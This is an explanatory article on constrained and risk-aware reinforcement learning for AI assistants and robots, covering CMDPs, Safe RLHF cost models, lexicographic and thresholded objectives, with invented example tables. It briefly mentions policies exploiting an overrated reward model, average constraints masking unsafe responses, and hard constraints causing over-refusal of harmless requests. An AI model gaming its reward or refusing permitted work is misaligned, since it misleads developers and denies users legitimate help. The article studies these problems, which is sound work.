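# Constrained and risk-aware reinforcement learning for holding AI agents to minimum standards on several behaviours

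## Rewards, costs and minimum standards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. One score is enough for chess, but it is a poor fit for a chat assistant that should give useful answers without helping people commit crimes or making up facts, or for a warehouse robot that should be quick without running into anyone. Constrained reinforcement learning handles such cases by using several scores, maximising one and setting a limit on each of the others.

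### Policy, reward and return

The agent is the program that acts. At each step, it picks an action based on the state, which is whatever it can observe of its situation. The policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The reward is the score that the agent is trained to maximize.

The assistant should be helpful but also harmless and honest. In the simplest arrangement, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole response, and the episode ends there. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the previous response. An assistant that books a trip by visiting a dozen websites has longer episodes, with a new state after every visit.

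The return is the total reward over an episode, and training maximises its average:

J_R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The reward at step t depends on the state s and the action a at that step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything random, including which prompts arrive, which response the policy produces and how the websites behave. With one prompt and one response per episode, J_R(π) is the average reward per response. The use of an average matters because limits on bad behaviour are also limits on averages.

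### Training from human feedback

Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, so developers estimate one from people's choices. They show annotators two responses to the same prompt and record which one each prefers. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign a number r(x, y) to response y to prompt x, so that preferred responses get higher numbers. Under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, the gap between two responses' numbers determines how often people prefer one to the other. A gap of 0 means that people split evenly, and a gap of 2 means that about 88% prefer the higher-scoring response. Training then starts from a model that already follows instructions, the reference policy π_ref, and maximises E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy's output probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets how strongly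 that movement is penalised. Developers include this penalty because, as Lambert notes, the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want. Without the penalty, the policy would eventually reach responses that the reward model overrates.

### A separate cost for each unwanted behaviour

A single preference score mixes several qualities. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer would be more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. An annotator who must give one overall verdict has to decide which quality matters more, and different annotators will decide differently.

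Dai and colleagues therefore asked their annotators which response in each pair was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. They trained one network, the reward model, on the helpfulness answers and another, the cost model, on the harmfulness answers. A cost is a separate score for one unwanted behaviour. Their cost model gives positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones, so zero is the boundary between the two. A developer who also cares about honesty could add a second cost, for example 1 for a response that contains a false claim and 0 for any other.

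Costs are easier to define for simulated robots because the simulator records every collision. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides practice environments in which a robot earns reward for reaching goals or pushing boxes and incurs costs for touching pillars, entering hazardous areas or knocking into vases.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent. It lists the states, the actions, the reward, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

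The constrained version, or CMDP, adds K costs and K thresholds. Each cost has its own return, J_Ck(π), which has the same form as J_R(π) with the cost in place of the reward. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Ck(π) ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K.

A policy is feasible if it meets all K limits. The set of feasible policies is the overlap of K sets, each containing the policies that meet one limit. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest return.

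Suppose a developer has four versions of the assistant and allows at most 5 responses per thousand to be harmful and 20 per thousand to contain a false claim. These figures are invented.

| Version | Average helpfulness | Harmful per 1,000 | False claims per 1,000 | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 9 | 12 | no |
| B | 7.9 | 3 | 31 | no |
| C | 7.4 | 4 | 15 | yes |
| D | 6.0 | 1 | 6 | yes |

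The solution is C. Version A is the most helpful, but no amount of helpfulness would make it eligible. Version B is well within the limit on harm, but this doesn't compensate for its false claims. Version D is safer than C on both measures, yet C is still chosen because the CMDP gives no credit for going below a threshold. A developer who wants that extra safety has to tighten the threshold or make safety part of the reward.

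People usually think of an honesty requirement as a minimum, but a CMDP as written above has only upper limits. Requiring an average honesty score of at least m is the same as requiring the negative of that score to average at most −m, so a minimum can be written as an upper limit. Some authors instead write the whole problem in terms of minimums. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, subtract each threshold from its score so that every requirement becomes "at least zero". They also allow the maximised quantity to be a weighted mix of several behaviours, so the developer decides which behaviours go into the mix and which get a minimum.

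There may be no feasible policy, meaning one that meets every requirement. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a mathematical blog post on what constraints add to ordinary decision processes, treats feasibility as a problem in its own right. With one requirement, feasibility is simple to check in principle, by maximising that behaviour alone and seeing whether the best achievable level reaches the threshold. With several, it may be possible to meet each requirement separately but not all of them together. For example, an assistant can always give a definite answer, or it can avoid ever giving a wrong one by answering nothing, but no real assistant can do both.

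### From communication networks to language models

Researchers were working on constrained control of Markov systems by the 1980s at the latest, before modern machine learning. The usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) credits for the model. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller optimises one objective subject to limits on the others.

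Those objectives come from telecommunications. Altman explains why the field needed them in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*. Telephone networks carried calls that all had the same requirements, but later networks carried voice, video and data together, each with its own acceptable delay and loss rate. Some networks offered a user's session a kind of contract that guaranteed bounds on delay and loss as long as the user kept to agreed sending limits. A minimum standard for an AI agent has much the same form, although harmlessness is harder to measure than packet loss.

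Robotics researchers adopted the model when they began training neural networks to control simulated bodies. OpenAI's Safety Gym gave them common tasks with costs attached, and Ji and colleagues built on it, comparing 16 algorithms across 54 environments. In 2023, Dai and colleagues extended the approach to language models by combining constrained reinforcement learning with training from human feedback, to their knowledge for the first time. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls their formulation the standard constrained objective for such training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) expresses it as maximising average reward minus the KL penalty, subject to an average cost no higher than a threshold.

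### The limit applies to an average

The standard model limits only an average over many cases, so a policy can be feasible even if some of its responses are very bad.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a very safe response offsets an unsafe one. The response to one prompt has a cost of −10, which is very safe, and the response to another has a cost of 5, which is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the two together meet a limit of zero on average cost. They call this "safety compensation", and it also occurred when they trained real models. The language model they started from had an average cost below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training under the average limit did not make it safer, because it already satisfied the constraint. Penalizing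 every violation during training reduced the number of unsafe responses.

The choice of cost causes part of the problem in that example. If a harmful response has a cost of 1 and any other response has a cost of 0, a very safe answer can no longer cancel a harmful one, and the threshold becomes a limit on the rate of harmful responses, such as 5 in 1,000. But the average doesn't show whether those five are scattered across different kinds of questions or are all answers to the same kind.

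A small problem in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, adapted here to the assistant, illustrates a further consequence. Answering an ordinary prompt earns 1 point for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. Answering a risky prompt earns 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and refusing it earns 0 on both. Average harmlessness must be at least 0. Suppose three quarters of prompts are risky.

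- If the assistant answers everything, helpfulness averages 1 and harmlessness −0.5, so the policy is not feasible.
- If it refuses every risky prompt, both scores average 0.25. That policy is feasible.
- If it answers a randomly chosen third of the risky prompts, helpfulness averages 0.5 and harmlessness exactly 0.

The random policy is optimal. It is twice as helpful as consistent refusal because it uses the whole allowance of harm. This is the correct solution to the problem as stated, so a developer who finds it absurd wanted to limit something other than average harm.

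### Three senses of "hard"

Writers on safe reinforcement learning often describe a requirement as a hard constraint, and they mean at least three different things by it.

Calling a requirement "hard" sometimes means only that it is stated as a constraint rather than as a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty is subtracted from the reward with a weight chosen in advance, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh it. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a policy that exceeds the cost threshold is ruled out whatever its reward. Algorithms often do solve a CMDP by using a penalty, but its weight, the Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. A requirement that is hard in this sense can still be violated in practice. Training may fail to solve the problem, and even an exact solution only has to keep the average cost within the threshold, so individual episodes can exceed it.

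A stricter reading is that the requirement *holds throughout training*. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish methods that may pass through unsafe policies on the way to a safe one from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe. The distinction matters a lot for a robot that learns on a real factory floor. It matters less for an assistant whose training responses nobody reads, unless that assistant can send emails while it trains. One measure of safety during training is the cost rate in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps taken, so two training runs that end with equally safe policies can have very different cost rates.

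In the remaining sense, the requirement *holds on every action*. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a glass and may release it only over a stable surface. A requirement that holds only on average would not be enough, because one mistake breaks the glass. Wachi and colleagues compare seven types of constraint, the strictest of which require the cost to stay within its limit at every step with probability 1. Intermediate options include a chance constraint, which caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and a constraint on conditional value at risk, which is the average over a stated worst fraction of cases.

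Dai and colleagues first used the per-action version, requiring a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They then limited the average cost instead, arguing that guaranteeing the safety of all possible responses is not straightforward with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this step as a relaxation, which means replacing a requirement with a weaker one that is easier to work with. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead writes a separate constraint for each training example, but these constraints cover only the examples in the dataset, which are far fewer than the prompts a user might type.

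An average limit and a per-action limit coincide in one case, when the cost counts violations and the threshold is zero. *FISAR* (2020) points out that a limit on individual actions can be written as a cumulative cost that counts 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of zero, no violation can occur, since there are no negative costs to offset it. Any threshold above zero permits some violations. At 0.001 per response, a million responses may include a thousand violations.

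A minimum standard can hold throughout training without holding on every action, and vice versa. Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 algorithm, aims to keep the average cost close to its limit after each training update, so its standard covers the whole of training but not single actions. Some of the methods in the survey by Zhao and colleagues aim for safety on every action, but only once training has finished. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires both. According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that stay safe during training either need substantial prior knowledge of the environment or explore so cautiously that they may never find the better policies.

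The term "hard constraint" is used in more than one sense. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions a survey from control theory and robotics that sorts constraints into soft, probabilistic and hard. In that classification, a cap on the probability of failure is a valid constraint but not a hard one. The safest way to interpret a claim about hard constraints is to check whether the formula limits an expectation, written E. *Safe RLHF* limits the expected cost, so its constraint is hard only in the way the problem is stated. The policy may break the limit during training, and the finished assistant may still write a harmful response.

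## Deciding which behaviours are requirements and which are preferences

Before training starts, the developer has to decide which behaviours go into the quantity that training maximises and which get a minimum. Someone must also decide in advance which minimum to relax if two of them conflict. Few companies would give equal importance to all five goals in the example from *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025), a customer-service chatbot that should be helpful, harmless, honest, concise and in keeping with the company's tone.

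A developer can classify a behaviour by asking what gain elsewhere would make up for a slightly worse score on it. If the developer can name one, the behaviour is a preference, and a weight can express the rate of exchange. If no gain would be enough once the score drops below some line, the behaviour is a requirement and the line is its threshold. If no gain would be enough however good the score already is, the behaviour has strict priority over the others.

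### The Pareto front

Suppose a developer scores four versions of an assistant on three behaviours, each from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The figures are invented.

| Version | Helpfulness | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every behaviour and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of versions that no other version dominates. A, B, C and D are all on it, because replacing any one of them with another makes at least one behaviour worse. A fifth version with scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.84 would not be on it, because D scores higher on every behaviour. The developer could discard that version without deciding how much each behaviour matters, but would have to decide that to choose among the other four.

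### Four rules, four winners

| Rule | What the developer maximises | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The average of the three scores | A (0.89) |
| Minimums | Helpfulness, among versions with safety of at least 0.90 and honesty of at least 0.85 | B (0.82) |
| Strict priority | Safety, with the other scores used only to break ties | C (0.97) |
| Worst dimension | The lowest of the three scores | D (0.85) |

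With a **weighted sum**, A's helpfulness and honesty make up for its poor safety. The winner depends on the weights: with 0.3 on helpfulness, 0.5 on safety and 0.2 on honesty, B beats A by 0.873 to 0.866. But no weights make D the winner, because D beats A only if safety weighs more than helpfulness, and beats B only if safety weighs less than 0.6 times as much as helpfulness. D lies in a non-convex part of the Pareto front, where maximizing a weighted sum never selects a policy. This is one reason a fixed weight can miss the policy that a constraint would select. However, an assistant that used A for a random 40% of prompts and B for the rest would average 0.860 on helpfulness, 0.866 on safety and 0.896 on honesty, which is better than D on all three.

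**Minimums** are the rule used in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A and D each fall below a minimum, so they are excluded whatever their other merits. B is the more helpful of the remaining two.

Under **strict priority**, helpfulness matters only when two versions tie exactly on safety, and measured scores almost never tie exactly. A version with safety of 0.971 and helpfulness of 0.05 would therefore beat C.

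The **worst-dimension** rule treats 0.85 for honesty and 0.85 for safety as equally good behaviour. If the developer switched to a stricter honesty grader that took 0.10 off every version, A would win instead of D, although no assistant had changed. A would still lead on the weighted sum by the same margin. Subtracting each behaviour's threshold from its score first gives the rule a better basis for comparison, because it then ranks versions by their largest shortfall from a threshold.

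Most real cases call for a mixture. The developer maximises a weighted sum over the preferences, subject to minimums on the requirements:

maximise Σ w_i·J_i(π) over the preferences i, subject to J_k(π) ≥ m_k for every requirement k.

Here J_i(π) is the average score of policy π on behaviour i, w_i is the weight of that behaviour, and m_k is a minimum. Suppose we add conciseness as a second preference alongside helpfulness, and B scores 0.60 on it and C scores 0.90. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for conciseness, B wins by 0.754 to 0.690. With equal weights, C wins by 0.75 to 0.71. No choice of weights can make A win, because the weights only rank versions that meet the minimums on safety and honesty.

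### Strict priority

Researchers call a strict priority order lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out when a developer needs one. To reduce preferences to a single number, standard expected-utility theory assumes continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. This assumption fails for someone who thinks one outcome is so bad that no gain justifies even a tiny probability of it. No single reward can represent that person's preferences, but two numbers can if the developer compares the probability of staying safe first and uses the quality of the safe outcomes only to break ties.

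Strict orders also have some advantages over CMDPs. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite, discounted problem with a strict order always has a policy that never randomises and is optimal from every starting state. A CMDP may have no such policy. For example, the assistant that answered a random third of risky prompts was optimal for a constrained problem, but it would refuse all of them if harmlessness came strictly first.

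In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms that train an agent on objectives in strict order of priority. Their policy-gradient version improves the first objective, then improves the second while keeping the first within a small tolerance of the level it reached, and so on down the list. The developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance how much safety is attainable, as they would to set a threshold. Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained ones in simulations. On a grid with unsafe squares, one lexicographic algorithm was the safest but never earned any reward, while two others matched the safety of the better constrained methods and earned the most reward. At a busy road junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as a driver acting at random, but they all got better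 at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. But if avoiding collisions was the requirement, the car failed it, and a rising reward makes that easy to overlook.

A strict order of priority can also spare the developer some tuning. *LexiSafe* (2026) used previously recorded data to train an agent with separate constraints for crashes and for speed. The agent met whichever constraint the developers ranked first before turning to the next. The weighted alternative needed a new search for weights on each task.

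A reward labelled "lexicographic" doesn't always put the primary items first, however. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas, using a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items met, so secondary items no longer affect the reward once the model is doing well. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items met, primary and secondary. An idea that meets three primary and four secondary items therefore earns 7, while one that meets all five primary items earns 5.

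### Counting each objective only up to its threshold

Thresholded lexicographic ordering combines priorities with minimums. The developer ranks the objectives and gives each one except the last a threshold. To compare two policies, the developer caps their scores at the thresholds, then goes down the list until the scores differ. With thresholds of 0.90 for safety and 0.85 for honesty, B and C tie on both, so B ranks higher because its helpfulness score is higher. When some policy meets every threshold, this method gives the same result as setting minimums.

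Comparing finished policies in this way is easy. Learning one is harder, and the most common method goes wrong. It builds on Q-learning, in which the agent estimates Q_i(s, a), the total future score on objective i if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the thresholded version to work by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári in 1998. It clips each estimate at the threshold τ_i:

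Q̂_i(s, a) = min(τ_i, Q_i(s, a))

In each state, the agent keeps the actions with the highest Q̂₁, then keeps those among them with the highest Q̂₂, and continues down the list. All actions that reach an objective's threshold are tied on that objective, so the next one decides between them. Li and Czarnecki warn that this rule may miss a threshold that another policy would meet, and that the resulting policies "can be arbitrarily bad".

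Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, show the failure in a problem with only two decisions. A spaceship carries goods to another planet and returns with the payment. At least 88% of round trips must succeed, and subject to that, the average trip should be as short as possible. Each leg has three routes:

| Route | Outward leg: success, average time | Return leg: success, average time |
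|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

The best plan is to go out directly and come back indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 on average, since only the 90% of ships that arrive make the return trip. Under the clipped rule, the ship instead returns directly, because teleporting back falls short of 88% and the direct route is the faster of the two that qualify. Given that return, going out directly would lower overall success to 81% and teleporting out would lower it to 76.5%, so only the indirect route out qualifies. The resulting plan also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9.

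The choice made at the far planet doesn't account for ships lost on the way there. Success rates of 90% and 100% from that planet are both acceptable, but after counting the 10% of ships lost on a direct outward leg, the overall rates are 81% and 90%, and only the second meets the threshold. A strict order without thresholds avoids this problem because counting the same losses against both options never reverses their ranking. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that choosing the best action in each state is optimal for strict orders.

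Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, ran the learning algorithm on this problem 20 times, with 20,000 trips per run. They also tried three fixes, and repeated each experiment with a learning rate that shrank to zero so that chance outcomes late in training could no longer shift the estimates.

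| Method | Correct plans in 20 runs | Correct plans with shrinking learning rate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped rule | 1 | 0 | Ignores trips that never reach the current state |
| Penalty for each lost ship | 10 | 20 | 0 of 20 at the constant rate once the route had an extra stop |
| Estimates that include all trips | 15 | 20 | 0 of 20 after a change in travel times made another plan best |
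| Choosing a complete plan before departure | 14 | 20 | The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of states |

Noise alone can flip a choice near a threshold. In one run, a plan with a true success rate of 81% had several lucky trips in a row and briefly looked like the best one. The original rule also has a separate fault that noise doesn't cause. With the noise removed, it chose the same inferior plan in all 20 runs.

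Ranking a requirement above a preference can fail even when nothing is left to chance. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes a maze where the agent must above all reach the exit and should otherwise avoid bad tiles. If later rewards count for less, only the final step into the exit reaches the threshold. Everywhere else the agent chooses moves only by how close they bring it to the exit, so it walks over the bad tiles. If later rewards count in full, every action meets the threshold because the exit is still reachable afterwards, so the agent has no reason to leave.

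Li and Czarnecki replaced the fixed threshold with a slack, accepting any action whose estimated value is within that slack of the best available. This removes a bias that clipping introduces, but small losses add up, and their guarantee only limits the total loss to the slack divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.01 per decision allows a total loss of 1. If a collision counts as a loss of 1 and ends the episode, a policy that is certain to crash still satisfies the guarantee.

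### Improving the whole policy at once

Policy-gradient methods avoid these state-by-state comparisons. They estimate how a small change in the network's parameters would affect the average score of the whole policy, and then move the parameters in the direction that raises it, called the gradient. Tercan and Prabhu adapt this to ranked thresholds. At each update, their algorithm:

1. estimates a separate gradient for each objective;
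2. finds the most important objective still below its threshold, or takes the last objective if all the others have met theirs;
3. removes from that objective's gradient any part that would harm a more important objective;
4. takes a step in the resulting direction, if there is one.

The third step is a projection. Suppose the network has two parameters, the safety gradient is a = (0, 1), and the helpfulness gradient is g = (3, −1). Following g would lower safety. Subtracting (g·a/‖a‖²)·a from g leaves (3, 0), which improves helpfulness and, for an infinitely small step, leaves safety unchanged. Real steps are larger, so safety falls if it curves downwards along that direction. Tercan and Prabhu therefore tilt the direction further towards the safety gradient, by an angle Δ that the developer chooses. An optional setting leaves out objectives that are well above their thresholds, so the agent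 can give up some of the surplus.

The first two tests of the algorithm used mazes of the kind on which clipped Q-learning fails. When the priority was to avoid bad tiles, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. When the priority was to reach the exit, 4 of 10 did. In a third test, which had six objectives, the agent had to find one particular fruit among the leaves of a binary tree, based on six nutrients. Clipped Q-learning and projection without the extra tilt both failed. The full algorithm succeeded, but only with a suitable Δ.

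*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results for Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm. The agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and then reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. With two goals, the agent trained with Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm got stuck on the more important one, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of choosing thresholds without prior knowledge. The agent trained with Skalse and colleagues' policy-gradient method ran into the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues' method also uses projections, but before each update it picks a random number N and trains only on the top N priorities, so the agent regularly practises the most important tasks by themselves. Their agent completed every task, but it failed when they removed the random selection.

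The repair is right in principle because it evaluates the policy as a whole, but there is still little evidence that it works reliably. The tests use small mazes, a tree and a simple map, and many training runs failed even on these.

### When no policy meets every threshold

A CMDP has no solution if its constraints cannot all be met at once. Suppose the developer of the four assistants requires at least 0.90 on both safety and helpfulness and maximises honesty. Only B and C are safe enough and only A is helpful enough, so no version meets both requirements. A CMDP does not rank its constraints, so it does not specify which requirement to relax.

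Thresholded ordering always selects an option. With safety first, B and C tie at 0.90, and B wins on helpfulness. With helpfulness first, A wins. The ranking determines the choice only when the thresholds cannot all be met together.

Tercan and Prabhu use this to reduce the ranked problem to a series of CMDPs. The developer solves for the most important requirement alone, then adds the next, and continues until the problem becomes infeasible. A binary search over the list needs fewer rounds. It is hard to know when to stop, because during training a requirement that can't be met looks much like one the agent is learning slowly. While any requirement remains unmet, one version of their reward depends only on the largest shortfall, a practical use of the worst-dimension rule. By contrast, an earlier gradient method by Uchibe and Doya (2008) ignores the most badly violated constraints until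 it finds a direction in which to update the policy. Tercan and Prabhu point out that those constraints could be the most important ones.

Thresholded ordering always gives an answer, which is a drawback when no version meets a threshold. Suppose the developer sets the safety threshold at 0.98, which none of the four versions reaches. Clipping then has no effect on safety, and the rule becomes strict priority. The rule selects C, which has a helpfulness of 0.60, and would still select it if its helpfulness were 0.10. A CMDP would have shown that the target could not be met. With thresholded ordering, the developer has to check which thresholds the final policy missed.

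### Where no clear line exists

With any threshold, a small change in the minimum can change which option is chosen. In the example, B exceeds the minimums for safety and honesty by only 0.01 each. If the developer raises the safety minimum from 0.90 to 0.92, C replaces B. Safety improves by 0.06 and honesty by 0.11, while helpfulness falls by 0.22. That may be a good exchange, but the constraint doesn't compare the gains with the loss. A weighted sum does, and with equal weights it favours B.

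Many behaviours have no point at which they suddenly become unacceptable. No particular length makes an answer too long, for example, and a slightly wordy answer is fine if the extra words help. Paunova suggests that whether conciseness is a constraint or a preference may depend on the context. She also warns that hard constraints can cause over-refusal, in which an assistant turns down harmless requests, although she still recommends them for safety. Shakerinava and colleagues, who study strict orders, say that these suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such objectives may be less common in practice.

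Tercan and Prabhu find weights most suitable when all the objectives share a unit, such as money. Safety and helpfulness don't, and a developer may need many training runs to find weights that produce the intended behaviour. In the example, equal weights ranked the least safe of the four assistants first, even though equal weights can look neutral.

This favours the mixed form, with only a few minimums. A minimum makes sense if the developer would refuse to release an assistant that scored below it, however helpful the assistant was. Everything else can go into the weighted sum. Safety can have a minimum and also be part of the sum. If the developer requires a safety score of at least 0.90 and also gives safety a modest weight, no gain in helpfulness can make up for a score of 0.89, but an improvement from 0.91 to 0.95 still adds to the weighted sum.

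## Measuring each behaviour and setting its threshold

To turn a standard such as "the robot should almost never drive through lava" into a constraint, a developer needs a cost that a program can compute and a threshold on the same scale. The threshold is easiest to choose for an indicator cost, which is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't.

### Costs that count occurrences

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used indicator costs to train video-game characters to cross a map under up to five limits at once. One set of standards required them to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. With indicator costs, these percentages can be used directly as the thresholds.

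The reason is that the average of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. For an indicator cost C and an episode with steps 0 to T, the cost return is therefore

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ·C(s_t, a_t) ] = Σ γᵗ·P(the behaviour occurs at step t).

Dividing this sum by Z = 1 + γ + … + γᵀ gives a weighted average of the probabilities, so the result lies between 0 and 1. The limit "at most 1% of steps" then means J_C(π)/Z ≤ 0.01.

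In an episode of 100 steps with γ = 1, Z is 100 and the limit allows one violation per episode on average. With γ = 0.99, Z is about 63.4. A violation at the first step then counts as 1.6% of the episode and one at the last step as 0.6%, although the developer probably considers them equally bad. Roy and colleagues avoid this unequal weighting by taking a plain average over all the steps in a training batch.

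Other costs have no such obvious scale. Roy and colleagues mention experiments from 2020 in which Zhang and colleagues had to train an agent without constraints to see what costs were typical before they could choose thresholds. An indicator cost makes that trial run unnecessary. The developer can also require a behaviour instead of forbidding it by replacing the indicator cost C with 1 − C, so "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time".

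The developer still has to choose the unit for counting violations. If an agent violates a rule on 1% of steps, independently at each step, about 63% of its 100-step episodes contain at least one violation. For an assistant that books trips, allowing violations on 1% of page visits is a very different standard from allowing them on 1% of trips.

An indicator also ignores severity, so a rude remark and instructions for a weapon each count as 1. A developer can account for severity by using a separate indicator and threshold for each level of harm. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides suitable labels for 265,000 question–answer pairs, covering 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. A person recovers from minor harm without outside help, while severe harm often affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. Some categories overlap.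 The labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, so if each category had its own threshold, one answer about fraud could count against both thresholds.

### Learned costs and their zero point

For harmful text, developers train a cost model, often on pairwise comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that an annotator finds response A more harmful than response B is

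σ(C(A) − C(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Because only the difference between scores matters, scores of 2 and 1 fit the comparisons as well as scores of −4 and −5. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not worsen the fit either. A limit such as "average cost at most 0" would therefore mean nothing on this scale.

Dai and colleagues used safety labels to set the zero point. Their annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. For each label, the researchers added a term −log σ(s·C) to the training loss, where C is the response's score and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The term is small when a harmful response scores well above zero or a safe one scores well below it. This has the same effect as comparing each response with an imaginary one that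 scores 0.

On test data, the resulting cost models gave 85% to 96% of responses a score with the correct sign and ranked 74% to 76% of pairs correctly. The labels are noisy, since annotators agreed on safety only 67% of the time.

The drawback of such a score is that its average, unlike that of an indicator cost, is not a frequency. Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. According to the model, a response that scores −3 has a 95% chance of being judged safer than the borderline response. But an average of −3 still allows very safe responses to offset a harmful one, which is the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues found. A developer who wants to limit the rate of harmful responses can train on the score but should also count how many responses score above zero.

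### Can comparisons push a safe answer over the line?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that there are too few labels to fix the zero point. A prompt with k responses has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. Five responses give 10 comparisons and 5 labels, and twenty give 190 comparisons and 20 labels.

Their example has two safe responses. One has a fixed score of −0.9, and annotators always judge the other to be slightly more harmful. Each comparison pushes the second response's score C up, and each label pushes it down. With N comparisons, the two forces balance when

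N·(1 − σ(C + 0.9)) = k·σ(C).

For five responses, N is twice k and the solution is C ≈ 0.1. The second response therefore counts as unsafe although it is labelled safe.

This calculation doesn't match the method it is used to criticise. In Dai and colleagues' published formula, each comparison includes the labels of both responses, so the label of a response that appears in four comparisons counts four times. The two sides then have equal weight, and the solution is C = −0.45, on the safe side of zero, however many responses there are. The example also assumes that all N comparisons involve the same response, but five responses give ten comparisons, and each response appears in only four of them.

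The errors that Pandit and colleagues measured in the older cost model are harder to dismiss. In one, a user writing a novel asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock, and the assistant replies that this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. On a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), the older model gave this reply 0.80, while their own model, a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, gave it 0.05. The older model also gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues conclude that the older model's scores depend more on alarming words than on meaning.

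They report that their model agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. This figure is the share of answers marked safe that human experts also considered safe. The older model does equally well on this measure but recognises far fewer safe answers. Of the same 1,000 responses, it marked 94 as safe, while the new model marked 786.

A fairer test used the same training data and the same 1,000 test answers for both models:

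| Cost model | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Unsafe answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 422 of 466 | 0 of 534 |
| New model | 22 of 466 | 8 of 534 |

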